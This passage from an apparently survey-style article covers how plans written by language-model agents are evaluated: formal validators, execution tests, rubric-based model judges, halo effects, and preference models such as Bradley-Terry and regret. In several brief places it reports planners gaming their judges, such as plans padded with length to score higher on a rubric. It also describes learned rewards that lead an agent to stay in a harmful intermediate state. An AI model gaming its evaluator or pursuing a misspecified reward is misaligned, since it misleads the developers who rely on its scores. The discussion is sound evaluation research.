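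In the online half, the model acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state before any action, but an action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. The best success rate fell to 40%. The task was no harder, since an agent could have written a full plan first and then carried it out, but the agents inspected the state immediately before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second model call to review each action hardly helped. Unmet preconditions ended 66% of attempts with the reviewer and 67% without. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen and could not inspect the state itself.

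The models recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts. Comparing two plans for such a task would not reveal that it is impossible. VAL would reject both plans, but proving that no plan exists requires a planner.

These success rates come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, none of which is among today's best models. The researchers avoided models trained for long reasoning because the prompting methods they were testing predate such models.

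Armony and colleagues first posted their comparison in August 2025 and have since repeated it with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 6 Sol. They discarded about a third of the attempts, which produced no usable plan, and evaluated the remaining 10,521 plans. They report that in the vast majority of plans that could not be executed in full, no action was executable. The first action failed in 58.3% of all invalid plans, which also include plans that ran but missed the goal.

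This finding needs careful interpretation because the simulation does not test any actions after the first violation. In the researchers' example, Gemma 4 began a plan by picking up block c, which sat on block a. The rules reserve "pick up" for blocks on the table and require "unstack" for blocks on top of other blocks. A person would understand what Gemma 4 meant, and if that word were corrected, the first two actions would run. The third would still fail because it stacks a block that the hand is not holding. The plan contained both a wrong word and a real mistake, but a score of zero does not distinguish between them.

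The averages also mix strong and weak models. Across all the problems, 54% of Claude Opus 4.8's plans were valid, compared with 5% for the small open model Qwen3 8B. On satellite scheduling problems, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 6 Sol each produced valid plans 39% of the time, but they failed in different ways. GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable 97% of the time, so nearly all its failures were incomplete plans. Claude Opus 4.8's plans were executable 74% of the time, so many of its failures were infeasible plans. A developer couldn't tell from the success rate alone that the two models need different fixes.

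Language models have done better in other tests. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared nine models from 2024 and early 2025 with the planner Fast Downward, and the best models solved 63.4% of the problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found newer models competitive with the best planners in the number of tasks for which they found a valid plan. The results depend heavily on the problems and the prompt. In Armony and colleagues' study, 58% of plans were valid when the prompt gave the problem in PDDL with a worked example, and 16% when it described the problem in ordinary language without an example.

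### Checking by execution

A validator can only apply the rules it has, so it will approve Plan A if those rules don't include the fact that the kitchen is locked. Testing a plan by execution has a big advantage here, because a robot that carries out Plan A will find the door locked even if nobody knew it was.

To test a plan by execution, a developer sets up the starting situation, an executor carries out the plan, and a person or program examines the end state. In the kitchen example, someone looks for a drink on the table. When an agent works with software, a program can read the resulting files and settings. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such programmed checks with human verdicts on 120 completed computer tasks. The programmed checks matched the human verdicts on 113 tasks, while a model judge working from screenshots and the record of the run matched them on 95.

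Developers can often use a simulator or a copy of the system when a real run would cost too much or have lasting effects, and simulated runs are inexpensive to repeat. But a simulator also follows rules that someone wrote, so if its kitchen has no lock, Plan A will succeed there too.

The result of a run also depends on the executor's skill and luck. Suppose the robot performs each step correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake makes the run fail. Plan B has eight steps, so it succeeds in 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of runs. Plan C has ten steps and succeeds in about 60%. A developer would need almost 900 runs of each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The validator can immediately confirm that both plans are valid and count their steps.

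Repeating the test with a better robot or with several robots helps to distinguish faults in the plan from faults in the executor, as does recording which step failed. An action can also run without having its intended effect. *As Expected?* (2026) has a language model compare expected with observed results. It treats failed actions as the easy cases because they leave the environment unchanged. When an action runs, the model has to interpret what changed.

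Finally, a result is evidence about a plan only if the executor followed the plan, and agents often don't. It can also be hard to tell whether they did. When Oota and colleagues asked two people whether agents had kept to their declared plans in 100 household runs, the two agreed only weakly (κ = 0.35).

### Who writes the rules

Formal checking moves human judgement to an earlier stage, when someone decides the rules. The rules for Plan B let the robot hold the key and the drink at the same time. If the real robot has only one gripper, the plan will fail at step 6, but the validator will still approve it. If the author of the rules leaves out the lock, the validator will approve Plan A and rank it first because it has only five steps. This repeats the uninformed visitors' mistake, but the formal check makes it look like a proven result.

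Using a language model to write the rules can make this worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL kept the intended meaning. Ramani and colleagues also had their models translate each plan into a formal model for a separate program to check. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 95.9%, excluding the 6.9% of cases with no usable verdict. Some of its formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan.

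Supporters of validators have two good replies. First, newer models write better rules, at least for standard problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system combining language models with PDDL that, with GPT-5.4, solved every problem in three of four PlanBench sets and over 90% in the fourth. Second, people can inspect and correct a written rule, while a judge's unstated assumption that the door is open is much harder to find. A domain also stays the same from problem to problem, so once the caretaker has added the lock, it applies to every later plan.

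Neither reply works as well for everyday goals, because people seldom state them in full. Plan B leaves the kitchen unlocked and the key with the robot. It is valid only because the goal mentions only the drink, and the caretaker might well call it incomplete. Adding "the kitchen is locked and the key is at reception" to the goal would fix this case, but someone would have to think of that condition first.

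*PerceptTwin* (2026) combines both kinds of evaluation for robots in ordinary rooms. Its simulator returns an error when an action's preconditions fail. A model judge then compares the scene before and after the plan and decides whether the outcome is what the user wanted. Evaluating the outcome still relies on judgement, but the simulator checks whether the steps would run.

Plans can also pass a formal check and still perform badly. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares plans that language models write with plans that a search program finds for agents using software tools. On tasks where the language models never produced an invalid plan, the search program did 9.8 percentage points better. This seems to be partly because the models' plans made changes that were unnecessary or in the wrong order.

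A plan can also reach the right end state by the wrong procedure. If the robot forces the kitchen door and brings back a drink, a test that checks only whether the drink is on the table will count the run as a success. A validator avoids this error because it checks every step and its rules contain no action for forcing doors. But it will accept an unacceptable plan made up of permitted actions, such as taking the key during a fire drill, unless someone has written a rule against it.

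An extension called PDDL3 can express rules about the route. In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an agent has to reach a red ball. The shortest plan has 4 actions and goes through a locked green door. Adding three constraints, which require the agent to keep that door locked, visit a certain room and have a box in another room at some later point, raises the shortest valid plan to 14 actions. A validator can check all three constraints, which a test of whether the agent reached the ball would miss.

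The models that Mantenoglou and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and o3, did worse as the number of constraints grew, so checking how a plan reaches its goal matters most for the plans that models do worst on. But writing these constraints formally takes expertise, and someone who knows that a door must stay locked may not know how to express that in PDDL, a planning language.

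## The case for scoring each quality separately

Supporters of separate scoring keep the human or model judge but replace "Which plan is better?" with a question about each quality. A caretaker who can't write PDDL can still answer a plain question, such as whether the robot has the key when it reaches the kitchen. A program handles anything it can compute, such as the total cost of a trip. If someone has already written a plan that works for the task, the judge may also get it as a reference.

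Plan D ends with the robot in the kitchen holding a drink, and a judge who gives one overall rating might score it quite highly because every step makes sense. If the judge scored feasibility and completeness separately, the plan would come out as feasible but incomplete, and the developer would know to add the missing steps. Separate scoring doesn't give judges facts they lack, though. A visitor who doesn't know about the lock will still call Plan A feasible, unless the caretaker has added "check that the robot has the key" to the rubric.

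### One judge per question

The Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) framework of Jia and colleagues uses several model judges, each of which scores one quality. In the main test, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4 with a different prompt. Each prompt contains a fixed definition of the quality, a description of the agent, one or two examples scored by people, and a template for the answer. The judge reads the trajectory, with repeated messages removed, and gives a score from 0 to 3 without using a reference plan.

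The plan-quality judge finds the plan in the trajectory, then assesses whether it divides the goal into as few steps as possible, assigns the most suitable tool to each step and gives a sensible amount of detail. If the agent replanned, the judge also assesses whether the new plan deals with the problem that prompted the change. The plan-adherence judge compares each planned step with the agent's actions, regardless of the plan's quality.

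The qualities are only partly separated, because one plan-quality score covers efficiency, completeness and the choice of tools. The judge can also see what happened after the agent wrote the plan, so its score may partly reflect the outcome.

To test the judges, one person scored the trajectories from 59 research tasks and another checked the scores. The agreement figures below treat the two middle scores as one. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha across five runs of the same judge, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no more consistency than chance.

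| Judge | Same score as the person | Correlation with the person | Consistency (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 69.5% | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| Plan adherence | 86.4% | 0.917 | 0.827 |
| Tool selection | 86.8% | 0.895 | 0.907 |
| Tool calling | 72.5% | 0.706 | 0.878 |
| Logical consistency | 88.1% | 0.764 | 0.732 |
| Execution efficiency | 35.6% | 0.623 | 0.934 |

The model unsurprisingly did better at judging adherence than quality, since judging adherence means comparing two pieces of text, while judging quality means working out what would happen if someone followed the plan. A rewritten prompt with more detailed scoring criteria raised the consistency of the plan-quality judge to 0.814, but a consistent judge can still disagree with the person. The efficiency judge was the most consistent of the six and agreed with the person least often. Jia and colleagues suspect that it sometimes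 marked agents down for faults unrelated to efficiency.

The best evidence for dividing the work comes from error detection. Together, the six judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in the trajectories (95%), while a single judge that looked for every kind of error found 154 (55%). However, using six judges also creates more chances for false alarms. Only 37% of the plan-quality judge's warnings matched an error that people had marked. This figure is very uncertain because only 14 of the 281 errors concerned plan quality, and some of the unmatched warnings probably pointed to real errors that people had missed.

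### Where people and judges agree least

Separate scores can also show which questions a model judge answers badly. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 307 household tasks, each with a hidden list of missing tools and things the user dislikes. When a plan broke one of these constraints, the agent learned of that constraint and had to try again. Three model judges also scored each plan from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, and a plan passed only if the judges' average score was at least 4 on every dimension.

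GPT-5's final plan satisfied all the constraints in 89.58% of tasks, but it both satisfied them and passed the rubric in only 67.75%. In one task, the user wanted to repair a table lamp with damaged wiring. GPT-5's plan was to unplug the lamp, label it "do not use" and store it in a box. The plan is safe and easy to carry out, but it leaves the lamp broken, and the judges gave it 1.33 for effectiveness.

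Eight PhD-level annotators then scored the final plans from 240 trajectories on the same eight dimensions. On six dimensions, the annotator's score exactly matched the judges' average in at least 60% of cases. Exact matches were less common for physical plausibility (whether using the tools as described would have the intended effect) and effectiveness (whether the plan would accomplish the task if every step succeeded). The judges therefore matched people least on the two dimensions closest to feasibility and task success.

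Over 80% of the model scores were within one point of the human scores. That is reassuring for an average over many plans, but with a pass mark of 4, a one-point difference can decide whether a plan passes. Only one person scored each trajectory, so we can't tell from the study whether the models were wrong or people would also disagree with each other about these plans.

### What a reference plan adds

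Model judges agree with people more often when they can consult a reference plan that works. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people on 720 plans. The judges decided whether each plan was correct, graded it from 0 to 1 and reported which of six kinds of error it contained, such as a broken constraint, faulty logic or a tool that doesn't exist. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people about correctness 92.22% of the time with a reference plan and 80.83% of the time without one.

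The published rates also make it possible to work out kappa and the number of mistakes of each kind:

| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 92.22% | 80.83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Incorrect plans approved, out of 307 | 44 | 96 |
| Correct plans rejected, out of 413 | 12 | 42 |

Without the reference, the judge approved 31% of the plans that people had rejected, compared with 14% when it had the reference. A user deciding whether to approve an agent's plan for a new task has no reference plan, so 80.83% is the more relevant figure for them. The higher figure applies to developers who compare planners on a fixed set of tasks and can prepare references beforehand. Even 80.83% may be optimistic for unfamiliar kinds of task, although newer models may well do better than Gemini 3 Pro. The annotators evidently knew the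 reference, since they also noted whether correct plans followed it. This may have brought their verdicts closer to those of a judge that had also seen it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, given a rubric, small, cheap models gave exams the same scores as expensive models did. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's value came from its official answer. A plan rarely has an official answer, because people can often reach the same goal in different ways.

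This may lead judges to penalise a good plan for differing from the reference. Sun and colleagues told their judges to assess whether a plan would solve the task, not whether it resembled the reference. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 98.1% of the 213 correct plans that followed the reference and 92.6% of the 54 correct plans that differed from it. The instruction seems to have worked fairly well.

Counting the steps that match a reference plan is much less reliable. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had a model compare agents' plans for 104 web tasks with plans based on expert annotations. After one round of replanning, the share of reference steps matched fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL. By this measure, the plans got worse, yet the agents completed more of the steps in their new plans and succeeded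 at more tasks. When they replanned, the agents had already explored the websites and knew things that their first plans had not taken into account. Some of the missing reference steps may also have been ones they had already completed.

The six error categories that Sun and colleagues used also helped models repair their plans. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised complete plans by six other models, which then revised them. On average, 23% of plans were correct before revision, 38% after general criticism and 54% after criticism that worked through the six categories. This supports the claim that separate scores help a developer see what to fix, but the final evaluation used the same categories, so some of the gain may come from writing plans to suit the judge.

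### Rules first, then scores

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, directly compared separate scoring with a choice between two plans. Their evaluator, which they built for the travel company Trip.com, starts with rules. A program checks that the itinerary has the required format, uses real flights and hotels from the database, visits attractions during opening hours and keeps events in order. An itinerary that fails a format check gets −3 points, and one that breaks a common-sense rule gets 0. An itinerary that passes starts with 2 points and can earn more for quality:

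R = 2 + w₃S_quality + w₄S_preference

S_quality is a weighted average of seven scores between 0 and 1, and S_preference is a similar average of up to four scores for what the traveller asked for. Rules produce most of the scores, and a model judges only meaning, such as whether the attractions are varied. Every valid itinerary gets at least 2 points, so an impossible one can't outscore it, however appealing it is.

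To test the evaluator, 203 travel experts compared 1,468 pairs of itineraries that had all passed the checks. Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The researchers then measured how well three methods matched these labels. In the first, a model scored each plan by itself from 0 to 100. In the second, a model chose between the two plans. The third was the hybrid, which combines rules with a few scores from a model. The table gives each method's accuracy, followed by Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in ranking (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). For plans scored alone, the figure in brackets leaves out ties, which otherwise count as wrong.

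| Model | Each plan scored alone | Choice between two | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.42% (57.06%); 0.0915 | 54.46%; 0.0820 | 56.50%; 0.1307 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.19% (62.04%); 0.1745 | 57.75%; 0.1575 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.17% (61.24%); 0.1890 | 60.09%; 0.1977 | 61.22%; 0.2155 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.64% (60.77%); 0.1701 | 58.22%; 0.1590 | 60.29%; 0.2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.43% (54.55%); 0.0618 | 54.46%; 0.0811 | 57.84%; 0.1573 |

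The hybrid beat pairwise choice with all four models that allow the comparison, but by only 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points. It also had an advantage, because Qu and colleagues had fitted its weights to the experts' choices. Its true accuracy is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. Even 61% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Any two of the three experts agreed on 71.69% of pairs on average (κ = 0.54), and all three agreed on only 59.00%. After the rules have removed the impossible trips, much of what is left to judge is a matter of taste, and separate scores can't make experts share the same taste. The hybrid's clearer advantage is that its checks for opening hours and real flights don't depend on a judge's opinion.

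### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics can also be used to train a planner when carrying out its plans would take too long. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this for research plans, which might need months of experiments to test. A language model extracted a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with ten features that a good plan should have. The model being trained was given only the goal. A frozen copy of it judged the plans and was also given the ten features and a reference solution.

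For each feature, the judge listed any of seven general faults, such as vagueness, weak justification or excessive cost, that it found in the relevant part of the plan. The feature counted only if the judge listed none, and the plan's score was the share of features that counted. Training then rewarded the model for higher scores.

Machine learning experts spent 225 hours evaluating the results. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals, and considered them sounder and more likely to lead to good outcomes. They also approved 84% of the rubric items. For medical papers and recent preprints from other fields, a panel of stronger models scored the plans, and training produced relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

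This shows that a rubric can steer a model towards plans that experts like. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether they work, and the main evidence for the rubric is itself a preference judgement. Plans could also score higher without being better. In early experiments, they became much longer during training, because a longer plan is more likely to mention each required feature and model judges tend to favour length. Goel and colleagues had to penalise plans that exceeded a strict length limit.

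Qu and colleagues trained their travel planner only on the scores that rules could compute, because a planner might learn to exploit a model judge. Trip.com's users accepted 16.1% of the planner's itineraries, compared with 7.35% of those from the system it replaced.

### Halo effects

All of this assumes that the judge assesses each quality independently. Suppose a judge likes the polished wording of a plan and so gives it 4 out of 5 for feasibility, completeness and efficiency. The developer sees three scores, but all three reflect the judge's opinion of the wording. Psychologists call this a halo effect and have documented it in human ratings for over a century. It is hard to detect because good planners tend to write plans that are good in several ways, so the scores should be somewhat correlated even without a halo effect.

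*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how a judge's overall impression of an essay affects the scores it gives for separate skills. Twelve model judges scored 2,377 student essays, including a set of Portuguese essays with separate scores for five skills. A statistical model estimated the score to expect from each judge, based on factors such as the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. If the differences between actual and expected scores rise and fall together across the five skills, the judge's overall impression is probably affecting all five scores.

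The models did show a halo when they gave all five scores in one answer. Asking about each skill in a separate call halved it. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the halo was worse in the models than in trained human graders. An earlier result had suggested it might be, but a closer comparison reversed that result. Rubrics that people fill in therefore have the same problem. The rubric in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, or any similar one for plans, would need this kind of test before a developer could treat its scores as independent measurements.

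Scoring each quality in a separate call is a sensible precaution, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs for this reason. Separate calls cost more, and they can't remove the effect entirely, because the judge still reads the whole plan each time. Jia and colleagues' efficiency judge, for example, had its own prompt and apparently still penalised other faults.

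Judges also differ in strictness, which is a particular problem for rubrics with a pass mark. Sunkavalli's judges correlated similarly with human essay grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Switching to a newer version of the same model could also shift scores by up to 133 points. If judges of plans differ as much, replacing the judge could change how many plans pass. Adjusting the essay judges' scores based on a comparison with human scores on 30 to 100 essays corrected most of the error that such an adjustment could remove.

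The wording of the rubric matters too. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) scored the same hints from an AI assistant with two rubrics meant to measure the same thing, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.127. When one judge scored the same hints twice, the correlation was 0.672, so random variation does not explain most of the disagreement. One rubric also gave higher scores to hints written without the assistant's memory, while human evaluators preferred the hints that used it.

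### Who chooses the weights

To choose between two plans, someone has to decide how much each score counts. The developer can pick the weights, as in the contact-centre rubric. Goel and colleagues chose to weight all ten features equally, so a plan loses as much for omitting a minor feature as for omitting an essential one.

Qu and colleagues instead searched for the weights that best reproduced the experts' choices. When travellers gave only a destination and length of stay, the researchers added preferences from a fixed list, such as a budget or a relaxed pace. The best-fitting value of w₄, the weight on these preferences, was 0.10, and w₃ was 1.00. Because the budget makes up 30% of the preference score, an itinerary that completely ignores the budget loses only 0.03 points (0.10 × 0.30), while one with the worst possible daily schedule loses 0.25.

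These weights may accurately describe how experts chose between itineraries, but a traveller who can't afford the hotel would choose differently. Fitting the weights to expert choices brings preference judgement back into the evaluation. That is defensible here because the experts are choosing only among trips that have already passed the feasibility rules. It would be much harder to defend if the weights also determined how much feasibility counts.

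Liu and colleagues avoid the trade-off by requiring a plan to pass on every dimension, so a safe plan that leaves the lamp broken fails. But a pass mark gives no way to rank two plans that both pass or both fail, and someone still has to choose the mark.

### What a rubric leaves out

Like a formal goal, a rubric covers only what its author thought of, so Plan B may get full marks even though it leaves the kitchen unlocked. An overall judgement gives the caretaker at least a chance to object. Developers can keep that chance by adding an open question to the rubric, such as "Is anything else wrong with the plan?", but the answer won't correspond exactly to any of the scores.

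A rubric can also require something that the goal doesn't. One research goal that Goel and colleagues used was to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. The rubric required a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. The goal called for improvements based on models' experience with the tools, but it didn't require imitating people. The imitation requirement seems to come from the method in the original paper, so a plan with a different and perhaps better method could lose a point.

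The problem is greatest when users ask for something in their own words. In Trip.com's records, 38.3% of users wrote a free-form request, such as a trip around Harry Potter locations, and only 22.4% ticked boxes for detailed preferences. When Qu and colleagues used only the rule-based scores to rank planning systems on free-form requests, the ranking had almost no relation to the full evaluator's (τ = −0.07). Removing only the model's score for whether the itinerary fulfilled the request had nearly the same effect (τ = 0.01). The evaluator gives that score a large weight, so some effect was inevitable. Still, the ranking for these requests depended mainly on one broad score for whether the plan gave users what they wanted, which is close to the overall judgement that separate scoring was supposed to replace.

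## What a choice between two plans can reveal in theory

An overall judgement can replace separate scores only if judges' choices reveal which qualities they considered. Suppose Plan A goes straight to the locked kitchen door, Plan B fetches the key first, and 73% of judges prefer Plan B. The judges may have cared about feasibility, but the standard model of such choices allows other explanations that fit the votes just as well.

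### The Bradley-Terry model

The model comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use it to analyse how AI systems learn from people's choices. Each option has a score S, and the probability that a judge picks Plan B over Plan A depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(B over A) = σ(S_B − S_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

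The function σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, each plan wins half the votes. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring plan 73% of the votes, and a difference of 3.5 gives it 97%.

To connect the scores with the four qualities, suppose a judge's score for a plan is a weighted sum:

S = w_F·F + w_C·C + w_E·E + w_P·P

F, C and E are the plan's feasibility, completeness and efficiency, as the judge perceives them after thinking through the steps. P is the plan's plausibility at first glance. All four range from 0 to 1, and the weights show how much the judge cares about each.

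Suppose the judges have heard that the kitchen is locked about half the time, so they give Plan A 0.5 for feasibility. If the door were open, five steps would be enough, so Plan A gets 1 for efficiency and Plan B gets 5/8, or 0.625. Both plans would deliver the drink if every step worked, so both get 1 for completeness. Plan B resembles how people in the building usually fetch drinks, so it gets 0.9 for plausibility, while Plan A gets 0.4. The last two columns give the weights of two imaginary judges, one who cares about feasibility and one who cares about plausibility.

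| Perceived quality | Plan A | Plan B | Difference | Feasibility judge | Plausibility judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 2 | 2 |
| Plausibility | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

For the feasibility judge, the difference in scores is 3.5 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 1. The plausibility judge applies the 3.5 to the difference in plausibility instead and also gets 1. Both judges therefore pick Plan B 73% of the time, and even an unlimited number of votes on this pair would not show which judge cast them.

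Votes on other pairs of plans help distinguish the two weights only if feasibility and plausibility vary separately. If the plan that seems more feasible always seems more plausible by the same amount, the votes determine the sum w_F + w_P, here 3.5, but not the individual weights. A judge who weights both qualities equally, at 1.75 each, would fit every vote as well as the two judges in the table do.

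The formula also explains why votes can only compare plans. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the votes. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that even unlimited votes determine the scores only up to an added constant.

Real people don't follow the formula exactly, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. A 73% vote for Plan B might also come from a group in which 73% of members always choose Plan B and the rest always choose Plan A. These complications make it harder to infer the judges' criterion from real votes than from votes that follow the formula.

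### Comparisons that isolate one quality

A developer can learn more by choosing the pairs carefully. If two plans differ in only one quality, nothing else in the formula can move the vote away from 50%. Each of these plans differs from Plan B in roughly one respect:

| Quality to test | Plan to compare with Plan B |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | The same steps, but the robot goes to the copy room for the key |
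| Completeness | The same steps, but the robot puts the drink on the windowsill instead of the table |
| Efficiency | Plan C, with its pointless walk |
| Plausibility | The same steps in awkward wording |

In the feasibility test, both plans have eight steps and read almost alike, but the key is at reception. If the judges know this, perceived feasibility is 1 for Plan B and 0 for the other plan. The feasibility judge then picks Plan B 97% of the time, while the plausibility judge picks it only 50% of the time.

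A 50% vote could also mean that the judges care about feasibility but don't know where the key is. The developer can tell them where it is and repeat the test. If the vote then moves towards Plan B, the judges did care about feasibility and had only lacked that fact.

Changing just one quality is difficult because awkward wording may also make a judge doubt that a step will work. Someone also has to know beforehand which plans are feasible, whether from a validator, a trial run or the caretaker's knowledge. Votes can therefore reveal a judge's criterion only when the developer already has information about the plans that the votes don't supply.

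### The judge's model of the world

Judges evaluate a plan according to their own beliefs about the world and the agent that will carry it out. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes sharply. This may be the best manoeuvre for a car with superior sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car drives like a person may find it reckless. The paper therefore distinguishes the agent's own model, which describes its actual abilities, from the observer's model of the agent.

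In this literature, a plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) expresses this as

E(π) = f(−min D(π, π′)),

where π is the plan, D is a measure of distance between plans, the minimum is over all the plans π′ that the observer expects, and f is any increasing function. This gives plausibility a formal meaning: a plan is plausible to the extent that it is close to one the judge would have expected.

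One of the distances that Kulkarni and colleagues use compares the actions in two plans:

D = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

The assumption is that observers expect the plans that are optimal in their own model. A visitor who doesn't know about the lock therefore expects Plan A, and the caretaker expects Plan B.

| Plan | Distance from what the visitor expects | Distance from what the caretaker expects |
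|---|---|---|
| A: straight to the kitchen | 0 | 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 |
| B: fetch the key first | 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 | 0 |
| D: Plan B, but stop after taking the drink | 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 | 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 |

The visitor finds Plan A perfectly plausible, although the robot can't carry it out. Even the caretaker's column doesn't measure success, because Plan D is closer than Plan A to what the caretaker expects, but neither plan gets a drink to the meeting room.

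Closeness can also be measured by cost. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) treats an agent's behaviour as inexplicable if its best plan costs more in the human's model than the best plan in that model. The visitor would see Plan B as eight steps for a five-step job. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) looks for plans that cost almost as little in the human's model as the best plan there, but it also requires that the agent can execute them, which rules out Plan A. A reward model trained only on visitors' votes has no such requirement and would learn to favour Plan A.

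A developer can also change what people expect. If the robot explains that the kitchen is locked, the visitor will expect Plan B. However, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* shows that the methods used to generate explanations can also generate lies, so when a vote changes after an explanation, it supports the plan only if the explanation is true.

People's beliefs also affect what they leave out of a request. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects any route to pass through the city centre. They want to see the centre but don't mention it, because it seems unavoidable. A metro route would meet the request, but the tourist wouldn't see the centre.

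The tourist may object when they see the plan, but a vote against the metro would not show whether they wanted to see the centre or doubted that the metro would get them there. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) suggest asking about specific facts, such as whether the route has to pass through the centre. They argue that asking "Are you sure that's all you need?" would fail because the omission comes from the person's beliefs about the task, not just from forgetfulness.

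### Reward and regret

A judge comparing unfinished plans or parts of trajectories also has to consider what could happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people do this. In the usual account, people prefer the part in which the agent collects more reward. In the alternative, they prefer the part with less regret, meaning that the agent's choices fall less far short of the best available. When nothing depends on chance,

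regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end)),

where R is the reward that the agent collects and V\* is the most reward it could still collect from a given situation. Either measure can supply the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, with regret counting negatively.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the drink and loses 1 point per step. It can also earn 1 point by picking up a piece of litter at the kitchen door. Since the best plan takes eight steps, V\*(start) is 10 − 8 = 2. Picking up the litter costs as much as it earns, so it doesn't change this total. Now compare two ways to spend the first two steps:

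| First two steps | Reward collected | Steps still needed | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to reception; take the key | −2 | 6 | 4 | 2 − (−2 + 4) = 0 |
| Walk to the kitchen door; pick up the litter | −2 + 1 = −1 | 8 | 2 | 2 − (−1 + 2) = 1 |

The reward account predicts that 73% of judges will prefer picking up the litter, while the regret account predicts that the same share will prefer fetching the key.

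The reward and regret accounts often make the same predictions about complete plans. Knox and colleagues show that they do so if both plans start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. When chance matters, someone who judges by regret prefers the better decision even if it turns out badly. They would not approve of buying a lottery ticket that happened to win, whereas someone who judges by reward might.

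Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short routes in a delivery game after learning what each event was worth. The regret account fitted better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward account and 0.69 for guessing. But neither account predicted individual choices well. At these losses, the regret account typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the reward account about 54%.

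The accounts also differ on whether unlimited choices would let a developer work out which behaviour is best. The choices are enough if people choose by regret, but may not be if people choose by reward. Suppose an agent loses a point for each step until it reaches a goal. If it gained a point per step instead, it would do best by avoiding the goal forever. But judges who choose by reward would make the same choices in both cases, because the change adds the same amount to any two parts of equal length.

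But the regret account assumes that judges know which action is best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show what can go wrong when they don't. In their example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge prefers a route that goes left. A learning system that assumes the person is right about the grid will infer that the person wants the robot on the left side. In the same way, it might infer from a visitor's vote for going straight to the kitchen that the visitor wants the robot to stand at the locked door.

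Marklund and Van Roy instead model a judge who scores a plan by adding the reward collected so far to an estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, a learning system can then separate the judge's goals from the judge's mistaken beliefs.

Mistaking a useful step for a goal can have serious consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only rarely, and only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state. If the learned reward gives even a small share of the goal's value to that state, the agent may maximise its reward by staying there forever, which is the worst possible behaviour by the person's real standard. The example is deliberately simple, but the standard learning method can produce this kind of error when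 people choose partly for later benefits.

### Changing the question

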